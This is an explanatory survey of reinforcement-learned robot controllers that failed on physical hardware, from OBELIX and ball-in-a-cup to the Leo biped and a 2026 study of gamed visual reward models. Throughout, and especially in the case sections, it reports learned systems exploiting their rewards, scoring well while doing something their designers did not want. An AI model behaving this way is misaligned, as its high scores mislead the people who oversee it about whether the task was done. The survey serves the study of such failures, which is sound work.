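# Learned robot controllers that failed on physical hardware, 1990s to 2010s

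## How a robot learns a controller, and how that can go wrong

A controller is the rule that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. Engineers often write that rule by hand or derive it from equations of the machine's motion. In reinforcement learning, the engineer instead writes a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and a program searches by trial and error for a controller that scores well. Researchers have used this method on physical machines since the early 1990s. In 1992, Mahadevan and Connell described OBELIX, a wheeled robot that learned to push boxes, and researchers later applied the method to arms, legged robots, radio-controlled cars and model helicopters. Many of the learned controllers worked, but others failed on the hardware in ways their designers had not foreseen. Some of those failures resemble problems now studied in AI alignment, the research on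 making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend.

### The parts of the problem

*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a 2013 survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, uses the example of a robot arm with seven joints that has to keep a ball bouncing on a racket, with an elastic string tying the ball to the racket. The *state* of this system at any instant is a list of twenty numbers, 2 × (7 + 3): the angle and speed of each joint, plus the position and velocity of the ball in three dimensions. An *action* is a list of seven numbers, one command per joint. The controller, called a policy and written as π in the literature, is a function that takes the state and returns an action, typically hundreds or thousands of times a second.

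The *reward* is a single number for each of those steps. A designer might reward the arm for bringing the ball close to a chosen height and subtract a little for wasted energy. The program maximises the *return*, which is the reward added up over time. For a trial that runs to step H,

J = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_H],

where E stands for the average over everything that varies by chance from one trial to the next. For tasks without a natural end, a common alternative gives later rewards less weight, J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Choosing γ looks like bookkeeping. But as Kober and colleagues point out, if γ is too low, the best controller by this formula can be an unstable one, which collects its reward early and lets the machine go out of control later. The search has then done its job, and the formula was a poor statement of what the engineer wanted.

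The program controlling the arm gets only a score for what the arm did, not the correct command. Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind image classifiers, instead provides the correct answer with every training example. Without those answers, the program has to try commands whose results are uncertain. This is called exploration, and on a robot it means physically moving the hardware.

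Kober and colleagues sort the difficulties into four "curses": dimensionality, real-world samples, under-modelling and goal specification. If each of the paddling arm's twenty state variables is divided into ten levels, there are 10²⁰ states, and visiting each of them once at a thousand states a second would take about three billion years. Any practical method must therefore generalize from the states the robot has visited to those it has not. Real-world samples are hard to collect because hardware wears out, somebody has to put the pole back on the robot's hand after each failed attempt at balancing it, and a trial cannot run faster than real time. The robot also changes as its grease warms up, so nobody can repeat an earlier trial exactly. The other two curses, under-modelling and goal specification, lead more directly to the failures.

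### Practising in a model

Trials on a physical robot are slow and expensive and can damage it, so many researchers first train the controller in a simulator, or model, that predicts the robot's next state from its present state and the action. An engineer may write the model from physics, or a program may fit it to recordings of the robot. Researchers then run the trained controller on the robot, and in many projects they use the new recordings to update the model and train again.

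Every such model has errors. They may be small at each step, but each prediction starts from the last one, so they accumulate and the simulated arm drifts away from the real one. A controller from a simulator often transfers well if the machine tends to settle by itself, but Kober and colleagues report that transferred controllers often perform poorly on tasks that need constant correction, such as balancing a pole on end.

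The first simulations of the paddling arm modelled friction, bounce, damping, the string and even air drag, and they indicated that the contact between ball and racket would be very hard to control. On the real arm, the bounces proved less critical, and the string stabilized the system by pulling the ball back towards the racket. Evidently a model can also be too pessimistic, and an engineer who relied on this one alone might have dropped a task that the robot could do.

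### Valuing actions or adjusting the controller

A program can search for a controller in two broad ways. In the first, it estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which is the return to expect if the arm takes that action now and follows its controller afterwards. The controller then picks the action with the highest estimate. The second is policy search, where the controller is a formula with adjustable parameters θ, and the program changes those parameters directly by comparing how well variants perform. A popular version moves θ in the direction that increases the return J fastest, θ_new = θ + α∇J, where α sets the step size. Peters and Bagnell write in their encyclopedia entry *Policy Gradient Methods* that a good controller often needs far fewer parameters than the corresponding table or function of values.

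For a robot, the important difference is how much its behaviour can change when the controller is updated. Suppose a controller picks the action with the highest estimated value, and in some state it estimates 5.02 for raising the racket and 5.00 for holding it still. The arm raises the racket. If one more trial lowers the first estimate by 0.03, less than one per cent, the arm holds still instead. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues pointed out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999) that an arbitrarily small change in an action's estimated value can determine whether the controller selects it. If instead the motor command is θ times the ball's distance from the racket, changing θ by one per cent changes the command by one per cent.

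In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often such switches happen in programs learning to play Atari video games with value estimates from a deep neural network. After a single update, the preferred action changed in about 10% of states. They had asked more than fifty practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Switching fell substantially when they used an algorithm that widens the gaps between the values of actions, which fits the explanation that switches happen when those values are nearly tied. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function, so the 10% figure should not be assumed to hold for the robots of the 1990s, many of which used tables or simple local models.

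Not every switch in preferred action is harmful. In the game Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still switched at each update after the score had stopped changing, and in several games the switches provided useful exploration. But many machines tolerate bad moves less well than a video game does. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) describes how errors in the values can lead a new controller to choose wrong actions when balancing a simulated pole on a cart. A few wrong actions in a row drop the pole, and the new controller ends up much worse than the one before it. Kober and colleagues describe a loop in which a small change in behaviour causes a large change in the values, which then causes a large change in behaviour, and they call such methods considerably more dangerous on real systems. *Model-Based Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration by Least-Squares Conditional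 Density Estimation* (2013) calls the approach "not safe" for expensive machines such as a humanoid robot.

Dozens of robots learned by estimating values, including the Brainstormers, a team of soccer robots that won RoboCup's mid-size league in 2006, so that verdict seems too strong as a general rule. Policy search also has a weakness. It searches only near the current controller and usually finds only the best one nearby, so it needs a decent starting point. Nor does a small change in the commands guarantee a small change in the result. When a robot balances a pole on end, a slightly different push can make the pole fall.

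### Four kinds of failure

Reward exploitation means scoring well through behaviour the designer did not want. Suppose the paddling arm's reward depends on the distance between the ball and the highest point it should reach. Kober and colleagues note that many solutions would then just lift the racket with the ball resting on it. This brings the ball near the right height and earns a respectable score without any paddling. Their example is an illustration, but Kober and Peters encountered reward exploitation in practice when they taught an arm to play ball-in-a-cup.

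A reward given only for success is much harder to exploit, but a robot may never earn it. A table-tennis robot that gets a point only for winning a match, for example, may never win one. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping, but each addition gives the robot another way to score without doing the task. Designers also have to weigh goals against each other, because hitting the ball very hard may win points but shorten the robot's life.

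With simulation bias, the reward can be sensible and the fault lies in the model. If a simulated ball bounces a little too well off the rim of the racket, a program that maximises the simulated return will tend to learn to hit the ball there, and the resulting controller will perform worse on the real arm than in simulation. Kober and colleagues compare this to over-fitting, where a statistical model matches its training data but fails on new data. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it model exploitation and say it occurs where the model is "erroneously optimistic". This optimism separates simulation bias from ordinary inaccuracy, because the search is drawn towards errors that make a task look easier but gains nothing from errors that make it look harder, like those in the paddling simulations.

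Exploration can damage a robot even when the reward and the model are both correct and the robot would eventually have learned an excellent controller. A common way to explore is to add random noise to every command. Ibarz and colleagues warn that when this noise is independent from one step to the next, the motion turns jerky and can ruin gearboxes and motors. Legged robots fall repeatedly while they learn, and arms can hit themselves or anything nearby. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) also raises the concern that exploration can damage the robot's surroundings, and it calls the choice of exploration strategy important but often overlooked.

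Distribution shift, finally, means that the situations a controller meets in use differ from those in its training data. Ibarz and colleagues mention controllers that fail at night because the room looks different, and walking controllers that stopped working after a few weeks because the robot had changed. In one grasping system, wear on the gripper's fingers consistently reduced performance by 5% within as few as 800 grasps. The controller can also cause the shift when a small mistake puts the arm in a position that the training data didn't cover, which leads the controller to make a bigger mistake.

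These categories overlap. Moving any controller from a simulator to a robot is a distribution shift in the broad sense, so it seems best to reserve "simulation bias" for cases where the search favoured controllers that exploit the simulator's errors. One accident can also fit two categories, as when a robot breaks a part while exploring and then has to walk with a changed body.

All four differ from failing to learn, which is very common and much less interesting. If every trial earns zero, the program cannot distinguish better controllers from worse ones, so nothing improves. Ibarz and colleagues tested two well-regarded algorithms on walking and grasping tasks with different delays between sensing and acting. Both learned efficiently with no delay and failed when the delay grew. An engineer can detect a failure to learn because the score stays low. Under reward exploitation and simulation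 bias the score is high, so the engineer may not notice the problem until someone watches the robot.

### Neighbouring methods

Two other ways of getting a controller use enough of the same methods to belong in this history. The first is learning from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot or moves its arm through the task, and the program copies the recording or uses it as a starting point. Many of the best-known results began this way, including the aerobatic helicopters, because a good starting point removes most of the need to explore. A controller that only copies has no reward to exploit, but it is very vulnerable to distribution shift because the person seldom demonstrates how to recover from the robot's mistakes. In a related method, inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers a reward function from the demonstrations. The designer must still choose which features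 the reward may depend on, and Kober and colleagues think this can take much the same insight as writing the reward by hand.

In evolution, the other related method, the program keeps a population of controllers, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. Kober and colleagues count such population-based methods as a form of policy search that uses only the return. An evolved controller can exploit a carelessly designed score or a faulty simulator as readily as any other learned controller.

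### What researchers wrote down

Most of the evidence about these failures comes from papers about successes. Kober and colleagues state that they survey tasks where reinforcement learning "has been successfully applied", and their tables sort well over a hundred references by method, with no column for problems along the way. They also write, presumably from experience, that naive attempts in robotics are "likely to be doomed to failure", but they do not count the attempts. Researchers tend to mention problems in passing. Ibarz and colleagues, whose review rests largely on their own projects, note that the ceiling lights had been switching off at night and spoiling the robots' camera images, and that two experiments ended with fewer than 1,000 trials because the people resetting the equipment began to get back pain.

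Nobody can compute a failure rate from published cases, because there is no list of the robots that never worked and no record of how many reward functions a team discarded before the one it published. Repeating old experiments would help, but Kober and colleagues name expensive, fragile hardware and differences between laboratories' machines as a key limitation of the field. Reporting is probably biased in both directions, since dull failures go unreported and funny ones get retold for decades. A well-described case can still establish that a failure happened, and sometimes how. Published cases are also likely to be the ones somebody understood well enough to fix, so they may make diagnosis look easier than it was.

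## Published cases of robots exploiting their reward

The most fully described early case of reward exploitation comes from ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player holds a small cup with a ball hanging from it on a string, tosses the ball into the air and catches it in the cup. Kober and Peters taught the game to a robot arm, and Kober and colleagues made it the case study in their survey, where they describe both the reward that failed and the one that replaced it. The other early cases are milder or have much weaker sources, but a controlled experiment published in October 2026 measured the same problem on a physical arm.

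### Ball-in-a-cup

Kober and Peters trained a robot arm to catch a ball in a cup mounted at its end, with the ball tied to the underside of the cup by a 40 cm string. Giving one point for a catch and nothing otherwise would not have distinguished near misses from worse attempts, so they began with a reward based only on the smallest distance between ball and cup during the attempt. The program then found movements that hit the cup with the ball from below or from the side. These movements are easier than a catch, and they scored comparatively well because they brought the ball right up to the cup.

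This reward can rank a useless movement above a promising one. In an invented example, the score is minus the smallest distance, in centimetres, between the ball and the centre of the cup. In one attempt the ball swings up and taps the underside of the cup, coming within 4 cm of the centre, and scores −4. In another the arm tosses the ball above the rim, and it falls past the cup 6 cm from the centre, scoring −6. The tap scores higher, although the toss needs only a small correction to become a catch.

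A catch would bring the distance close to zero and score better than both, so the best controller under this reward was probably the one Kober and Peters wanted. But they used policy search, which tries only movements close to the current one. To turn a tap on the underside of the cup into a catch, the robot has to move the ball away from the cup and over the rim, and the first variations in that direction score worse than the tap. The search therefore gets stuck at what Kober and colleagues call a local optimum. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that certain kinds of added reward leave the best controller unchanged, but that guarantee is of little use when the search never reaches that controller.

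For the second version, Kober and Peters used the fact that a ball can only enter the cup from above. They scored a single instant, t_c, when the ball passes the height of the rim on its way down:

r(t_c) = exp(−100 × [(x_c − x_b)² + (y_c − y_b)²]).

Here (x_c, y_c) is the horizontal position of the cup and (x_b, y_b) that of the ball, in metres, so the square brackets hold the squared horizontal miss. At every other instant the reward is zero. A ball that comes down exactly over the centre earns 1. For a miss of 5 cm the squared miss is 0.0025, and the reward is exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. For 10 cm it is exp(−1), about 0.37, and by 20 cm it has dropped to about 0.02. The invented attempts now come out in a sensible order:

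| Invented attempt | First reward | Replacement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ball taps the underside, 4 cm from the centre | −4 | 0 |
| Ball falls past the rim, 6 cm from the centre | −6 | 0.70 |
| Ball falls past the rim, 10 cm from the centre | −10 | 0.37 |

Under the new reward, an attempt in which the ball never rises above the rim earns zero, so Kober and Peters had to start from a movement that already lifted the ball high enough. A person provided it by holding the arm and playing the game with it, while the motors supported only the arm's own weight and the computer recorded the joints' movements. When the robot repeated the movement by itself, the ball went up but missed the cup by several centimetres. By the formula above, a miss of that size already earns a good part of the full reward.

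The program described the movement, which lasted about three seconds, with 217 numbers, 31 for each of the seven joints. It varied these numbers from attempt to attempt and used the ten best earlier attempts to move towards the variations that had earned the most reward. In five runs of about an hour each, the robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 attempts and caught it regularly after 70 to 80. Demonstrations by other people also worked, whether they swung the ball or pulled it straight up, with learning taking 60 to 130 attempts. Someone had to stand by throughout because the string kept tangling and the cameras sometimes lost the ball, in which case a person corrected the reward by hand.

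All these results come from the physical arm, but the exploit may have happened only in simulation. Kober and colleagues describe it in two sentences, without scores or a number of attempts, and don't say where it happened. They tuned the algorithm in simulation and report that the first run on the real robot "directly worked", so quite possibly the physical arm never hit its cup from below with the ball. Movements that caught the ball in their simulation usually missed by several centimetres on the arm, and vice versa. Knocking the ball against the outside of the cup needs much less precision than a catch, so the exploit would presumably have worked both on the arm and in simulation. The account is still good evidence that the first reward failed, because the researchers were reporting a fault in their own design and published the formula that fixed it.

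The second reward also has a loophole. It scores only the moment when the ball passes the rim, so a ball that drops in and bounces out would earn as much as one that stays. Kober and colleagues don't mention this problem, perhaps because the search started so close to a proper catch.

Other researchers who taught robot arms the same game handled the problem differently. Nemec and colleagues, whose 2010 experiment Kober and colleagues summarise, programmed the catch by hand and left only the upward swing to be learned. In *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019), the main reward is a point for a catch, but the robot also practises with easier rewards, such as one for getting the ball above the rim. Another is a bell-shaped score around the centre of the cup, which is set to zero whenever the ball is below the cup's base. This stops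 the robot from scoring by bringing the ball towards the cup from underneath, much as Kober and Peters had done.

*Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (2020) measured success with a reward of 1 if the ball was in the cup and 0 otherwise, so a tap on the underside earned nothing. The game was also easier in some respects, with a cup 20 cm across and a 5 cm ball. A hand-written routine untangled the string well enough for the robot to practise mostly unattended. If a robot can practise for long enough, its designers have less need of the partial rewards that caused the problem.

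### Paddling, Lego and a Roomba

In the ball-paddling example, the arm lifts the racket with the ball resting on it. This is weaker evidence, because Kober and colleagues write only that many solutions "would" do this, not that a robot did. The remark may well come from experience, since researchers had by then taught a physical arm to paddle.

A line-following robot built from Lego is also cited as a case of reward exploitation. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004), a conference paper, describes running Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates the values of actions, on board a physical robot for two tasks. Vamplew discusses why the results differed between the tasks as part of judging whether the kits suit a course on reinforcement learning. The paper is a respectable source, but the difference in results doesn't by itself show that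 the robot exploited its reward, because one task can go worse than another for many reasons, such as poor sensors or too little practice.

The Roomba case has the weakest source, a social-media post included in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list begun in 2018. The post's writer connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed but penalised it for hitting the bumper sensors. The robot reportedly learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

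The explanation is plausible, since the owner wanted to penalise collisions but the formula could only penalise bumper signals, and a robot that backs into a chair leg produces none. As quoted, though, the post gives no formula, no training time and no record of how the robot drove before and after. The writer says the robot was physical, but this can't be checked from the post. The case is a good illustration and shouldn't count for much more, although anyone with a Roomba could try to repeat it. The simulated bicycle of Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), also often cited in discussions of reward design, is documented in a paper but involved no physical machine.

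### Scores from people

One way to avoid relying on a bad reward formula is to have a person judge the robot's attempts. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) tried this in *Active Reward Learning* on a physical KUKA arm with a five-fingered hand. The hand had to pick up a small cardboard box with 350 g of metal bars inside. The program had no camera and used only the fingertip forces, which it calculated from the strain on the joints.

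For comparison, the researchers also wrote a reward by hand, which aimed for a certain total force across all the fingers. With this reward the robot learned to lift the box reliably in two trials, and by the end of a third it managed ten grasps out of fifteen. But it didn't keep the box in its original orientation, which the researchers had wanted it to do. This fits the definition of reward exploitation only loosely, because the formula contained nothing about orientation and the researchers themselves call it naive, so the robot did roughly what they had asked for. The case is better evidence than ball-in-a-cup in that the robot certainly learned the unwanted behaviour on the physical arm, and the researchers compared it with a version that did better.

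In that version, the program predicted how a person would rate each grasp, using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If the uncertainty was large compared with the usual scatter in the person's ratings, the robot repeated the grasp and the person scored it between −1000 and 1000. Otherwise the program used its own prediction. Each trial ran to 150 grasps, of which the person rated only 6 in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. During the third trial a thumb joint failed, and the robot had to find another grip. In all three trials it learned to lift the box firmly and keep its orientation. Using the ratings from the first trial, the robot then learned to grip a wooden pestle without any further ratings.

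The learned reward used the same fingertip forces as the formula that had failed. Neither measured orientation, so the learned reward must have relied on patterns of force that tended to go with well-oriented grasps. A robot could in principle find a grasp with the right forces and the wrong orientation. Daniel and colleagues report no such grasp, but their experiment gave the robot little opportunity to find one. The search method kept each new controller close to the previous ones, where the ratings still applied, and the search lasted only 150 grasps. The raters were also unusually well informed, since Daniel and colleagues rated the grasps themselves, according to the journal version (Daniel 2015).

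The journal version also describes a simulated task in which an arm swings a pendulum upright. Some solutions overshot the top before settling there, so the researchers added a second quantity to the reward to reduce the overshoot before moving to the physical arm.

### Learned visual rewards in 2026

Some researchers now replace both the formula and the human rater with a learned reward model, a neural network that scores an attempt from camera images and the instruction. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what robots learn from such scores. The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot pulled the upper drawer further out and didn't open the middle one, this counted as a wrong-object failure. The controller was a neural network that produces short sequences of arm movements, and its reward came from Robometer,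 a published model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has succeeded.

In simulation, the controller started with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures. Training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, averaged over five training runs. Repeating the training with a reward calculated from how far the middle drawer had actually opened raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised both rates by about as much as Robometer did. With either model, the success rate alone would have suggested that the training was going well.

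Luo and colleagues then ran the controllers, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a real cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row below covers 120 trials, and each row for trained controllers combines three separately trained controllers with 40 trials each.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
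| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Before the first trial, the researchers chose as their main comparison the rate of wrong-object failures under Robometer and under the true measure. The rate was 14.2 percentage points higher under Robometer, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The three controllers trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials each, while those trained on the true measure did so 3, 5 and 4 times. The evidence that Robometer increased successes on the real arm is weaker. There were 21 successes instead of 13, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

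Luo and colleagues explain the double increase with a formula for training that seeks high scores but penalises departures from the starting controller. If π₀(τ) is the starting probability of an attempt τ and r(τ) is its score, then ideal training of this kind makes the new probability proportional to

π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β),

where a larger β holds the controller closer to where it began. When the training is gentle, any outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. At the start, Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Most attempts opened neither drawer properly and scored far lower, about 0.18 on average. If β is 1 and each attempt gets the average score of its group, successes rise from 17.2% to about 23% and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to about 18%, both at the expense of the feeble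 attempts. Robometer doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. It only has to score the wrong drawer well above a typical failure.

This also explains why an ordinary accuracy test misses the problem. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting controller, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time, but most of those failures are easy to recognise. For wrong-object failures, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than chance. On videos of the starting controller on the real arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a higher average score than successes, 0.59 against 0.34, though these averages come from only 10 and 13 attempts.

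Harder optimisation can also lower the success rate. In a more restricted simulation, the program could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which made the controller move differently. In one run it settled on the highest-scoring sequences, and successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would notice this drop, but could more easily miss the milder case, in which the robot succeeds more often and also does the wrong thing more often.

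The explanation relies only on attempts by the starting controller, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube beside it. They predicted that training on Robometer would increase stacking of the decoy in just one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. These results support the explanation much more strongly than if it had been fitted to them afterwards, but they come from simulation, and the hardware trials covered only the drawers.

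Their repair, like the one for ball-in-a-cup, adds knowledge about the task to the reward. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, redraws the images and has Robometer score them. A robot that has opened only the upper drawer now gets the same score as if it had opened nothing. On the real arm, controllers trained this way had 10.8% wrong-object failures and about as many successes as the ordinary Robometer controllers, though their trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them. The method requires a simulator in which the program can move objects back. Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if an unnamed object had moved, but it failed on the drawer task because the robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

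## Published cases of robots and cars failing while they learned

Machines that learn on their own hardware can fail for reasons other than a badly chosen reward. Accounts from the 1990s onwards describe robots that wandered without earning any reward, sensors that gave false readings and motors with broken gears. Researchers trained some of the best-known early robots entirely in simulation, so those cases can't show how learning on hardware affects a machine, although they record other problems.

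### Wheeled robots, 1991 to 2002

In *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning* (1991), Prescott and Mayhew trained a three-wheeled vehicle, in simulation only, to drive around a room without hitting anything. It measured the distance to the nearest obstacle straight ahead and 60 degrees to either side. Prescott and Mayhew foresaw that if they penalised only collisions, the best strategy would be to stand still or drive in a small, safe circle, so they added a reward for keeping up a good speed. After 50,000 training steps, the vehicle travelled 47.4 m on average between collisions, compared with about 0.9 m before training. They don't mention a vehicle that stood still, so they seem to have prevented this failure without observing it. Collisions also caused them no trouble, because the program moved the vehicle to a random place whenever it got stuck.

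A physical robot that gets stuck has to free itself or wait for somebody to do it. OBELIX, Mahadevan and Connell's 1992 box-pushing robot, practised freeing itself on the real machine. According to *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asada, Noda and colleagues, 1996), OBELIX's designers split the job into finding a box, pushing it and getting unwedged, and applied Q-learning, a common method for estimating the values of actions, to each part. OBELIX had only bumpers and sonar, which detect nearby objects, so it didn't learn to take a box to a particular place.

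Asada and colleagues wanted a robot to act on things further away, so they put a video camera on a small radio-controlled vehicle and gave it the task of shooting a ball into a goal. An image-processing program reduced each picture to one of 319 states, based on the size and position of the ball and the goal in the picture and which way the goal faced. The reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. A reward based on distance would have made learning much faster, but they were worried about local optima, a problem the ball-in-a-cup robot later had. They trained the controller with Q-learning entirely in simulation and did no further training on the robot.

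In their first attempt, they started the simulated robot and the ball at arbitrary positions. The robot almost always drove off the field without scoring, and after a week of computing the program still hadn't learned the task. Asada and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified worst case, in which the robot is *k* steps from the goal and only one of its *m* actions brings it a step closer. A robot that chooses at random then needs up to mᵏ attempts to score once, and that first goal corrects only the estimate for the last step. To learn all the steps it needs up to

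m + m² + … + mᵏ

attempts. With three actions and ten steps, this comes to 88,572. If the robot instead starts one step from the goal, learns that step, and then starts from two steps away, it needs at most m × k attempts, or 30. Asada and colleagues arranged the training in this way, with the first attempts close to the goal, and the simulated robot learned to find the ball, dribble it and shoot.

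They then tried the controller on the real vehicle almost 100 times. It scored about 60% of the time, which they describe as about 20% worse than in simulation. They mainly blame the ball, which often rolled in unpredictable directions because its centre of mass was off-centre. The second cause was the camera: when they checked how the program read the pictures, about 60% of the readings were completely correct and 15% were completely wrong because of noise from the video transmitter. Most of the other errors made the ball look smaller and therefore further away. This didn't matter when the ball was straight ahead, since the robot should drive forward anyway, but the robot missed when the ball was off to one side.

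Some problems had already appeared in simulation. The camera saw only 36 degrees of the field, and a robot that had lost sight of the ball moved at random, because the program had a single "ball lost" state whichever way the ball had gone. Asada and colleagues replaced it with two states, lost to the left and lost to the right, and the robot then turned the correct way. They also tried to make training more realistic by adding a delay, because the real robot acted on pictures that were two video frames old. A controller trained with the delay scored only 60% of the time, against 75% for one trained without it, so they used the second controller. Later in the 1990s, researchers who taught a robot to back up a trailer also had difficulty moving between simulation and hardware, and drew lessons about careful experimental procedure.

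A simulated robot can wait a week for its first goal, but a physical one has a battery. Smart and Kaelbling, in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (2002), estimated how long a robot would take to find its first reward if it steered at random. Their robot had to follow a corridor, with a reward only at the far end. In simulations of a 10 m corridor, random steering took over two hours to reach the end even with the most favourable limit on turning speed. Without walls to guide the robot, the search took longer still. In a second set of simulations, the robot started on an open floor, pointing straight at its goal with nothing in the way:

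| Starting distance | Runs that reached the goal within a week | Average time of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 46.2% | 2.03 hours |
| 2 m | 25.0% | 6.24 hours |
| 3 m | 18.7% | 6.54 hours |

The real robot started about 3 m from its goal, and its battery didn't last six and a half hours. The averages also leave out every run that failed, so the typical wait was much longer than the averages. Smart and Kaelbling acknowledge that a better-informed way of choosing actions might be faster, but a program that knows nothing about the task has little information to base its choices on.

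On the physical robot, training for each task took about two hours in total, because a person or a simple program first drove the robot to the goal while the learning program trained on the data. Every five runs, Smart and Kaelbling switched learning off and tested the robot from ten fixed starting positions. In these tests, performance dropped slightly when the learned controller took over the steering, then improved again. Smart and Kaelbling attribute the drop to situations that hadn't come up during the earlier driving, which makes it a mild case of distribution shift.

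### Leo, a walking robot that broke its gears

Bad commands can do more damage to walking robots, because they fall over. Schuitema's *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* (2012) describes the damage in unusual detail. His two-legged robot, Leo, was about 50 cm tall and weighed 1.7 kg. A boom supplied power and kept it from falling sideways as it walked in circles, and it could stand up by itself using its one arm. Schuitema and his colleagues at Delft had designed it specifically for reinforcement learning, with foam bumpers and motors that were easy to replace.

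An early version of the robot Leo walked for about eight hours under a hand-written controller, taking over 43,000 steps and falling 30 times. Under a learning controller, it broke down after about five minutes. In the walking experiments, the program chose one of seven voltages, between −10.7 and 10.7 volts, for each of three motors 30 times a second. It made 5% of these choices at random, about one and a half per second. A random choice can switch a motor from full power in one direction to full power in the other, which jolts the gears. Although the gears were all metal, the researchers regularly found some with broken teeth.

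Schuitema attributes the damage to both the random voltages and the impact of the feet on the floor, but he didn't measure their effects separately. A robot that is still learning also falls more often. Even the hand-written controller left the hip gearboxes severely damaged after eight hours of ordinary walking. The difference between eight hours and five minutes is good evidence that learning wore the robot out much faster, but it doesn't show how much of the wear came from exploration.

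To protect the gears, Schuitema placed elastic couplings between the motors and the joints. The knee gearboxes then survived for hours, but the hip gearboxes still broke after 5 to 10 minutes of learning to walk. Softer couplings extended this to about 30 minutes. However, softer couplings make the measured position of the leg less accurate, because the sensors measure the position of the motor and not the twist in the coupling. At the motor's full torque of about 2.5 Nm, a knee coupling with a stiffness of 150 Nm per radian twists by about 1 degree, and the softer hip coupling, at 53 Nm per radian, twists by about 2.7 degrees. Schuitema didn't know how this affected learning, but the only alternative was to redesign the robot.

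Leo still couldn't have learned to walk from scratch. In simulation, learning took up to three hours on a flat floor and about six hours once Schuitema included the control delay and the unevenness of the laboratory floor. He estimated that the robot would fall at least 5,000 times before it could walk. The designers had made Leo small so that falls would do less damage, but this made bumps of a few millimetres large relative to its legs. In simulation, the uneven floor roughly doubled the number of falls. They eventually levelled the real floor with foam and laminate.

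The reward also had to be set carefully. The robot earned 300 points for each metre that a foot moved forward and lost 125 for each fall. When the penalty was too small, the simulated robot spent long periods stretching one leg as far forward as it could and then falling over. A lunge of 40 cm earns 120 points, so with a penalty of only 100, the robot would have gained 20 points by lunging and falling.

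To avoid most of the falls, Schuitema let a hand-written controller walk the real robot, Leo, for about five minutes while the program estimated the values of its actions. The learned controller then took over and continued to learn. When he had tried this in simulation with a three-minute period, performance dropped after the change, as it did with Smart and Kaelbling's robot. Schuitema suggests that the simulated program had made too few updates, and that it had rarely seen the exact voltages it could now choose, because the hand-written controller wasn't restricted to seven voltage levels. He used a longer period on the real robot to make the drop smaller. Performance still dropped at first, but Leo recovered and walked about as well as before, sometimes better. During the four and a half hours of the experiment, Leo broke down every 30 minutes on average, usually because of a hip gearbox.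 Repairs were so expensive that Schuitema ran the experiment only once, and he calls it a proof of concept.

A robot's body can make learning much safer. In 2004, Tedrake, Zhang and Seung taught a small biped to walk. The biped was naturally stable, so a poor change to its controller was less likely to make it fall. Schuitema counts it among the robots that learned at a coarse time scale, such as once per footstep. Leo, by contrast, chose new voltages 30 times a second and also had to learn to keep its balance.

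### False readings and hot motors

Leo's sensors and motors could also mislead the learning program. The clearest case comes from an easier task, in which the researchers fixed the robot's torso to a stand and one leg learned to place its foot on a step. The program received 100 points when the toe and heel sensors both registered contact, and lost 3.75 points for every twentieth of a second before that. The leg normally learned this in about 15 minutes. In one experiment, however, the toe sensor broke and reported contact all the time, so a signal from the heel was enough to earn the 100 points. Schuitema writes in a footnote that while the researchers were on a coffee break, the leg learned to curl backwards and press its heel against the robot's lower torso.

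This is reward exploitation, and it certainly happened on the physical robot, whereas the ball-in-a-cup case may not have. The footnote gives no scores, but the explanation follows directly from the reward, which depended on two contact signals and no measurement of the foot's position. The original reward was reasonable as long as both sensors worked. Schuitema left runs that ended in hardware failure out of the published learning curve, including one with a stuck toe sensor that may have been this one, so a reader who saw only the curve would conclude that the leg learned the task without trouble.

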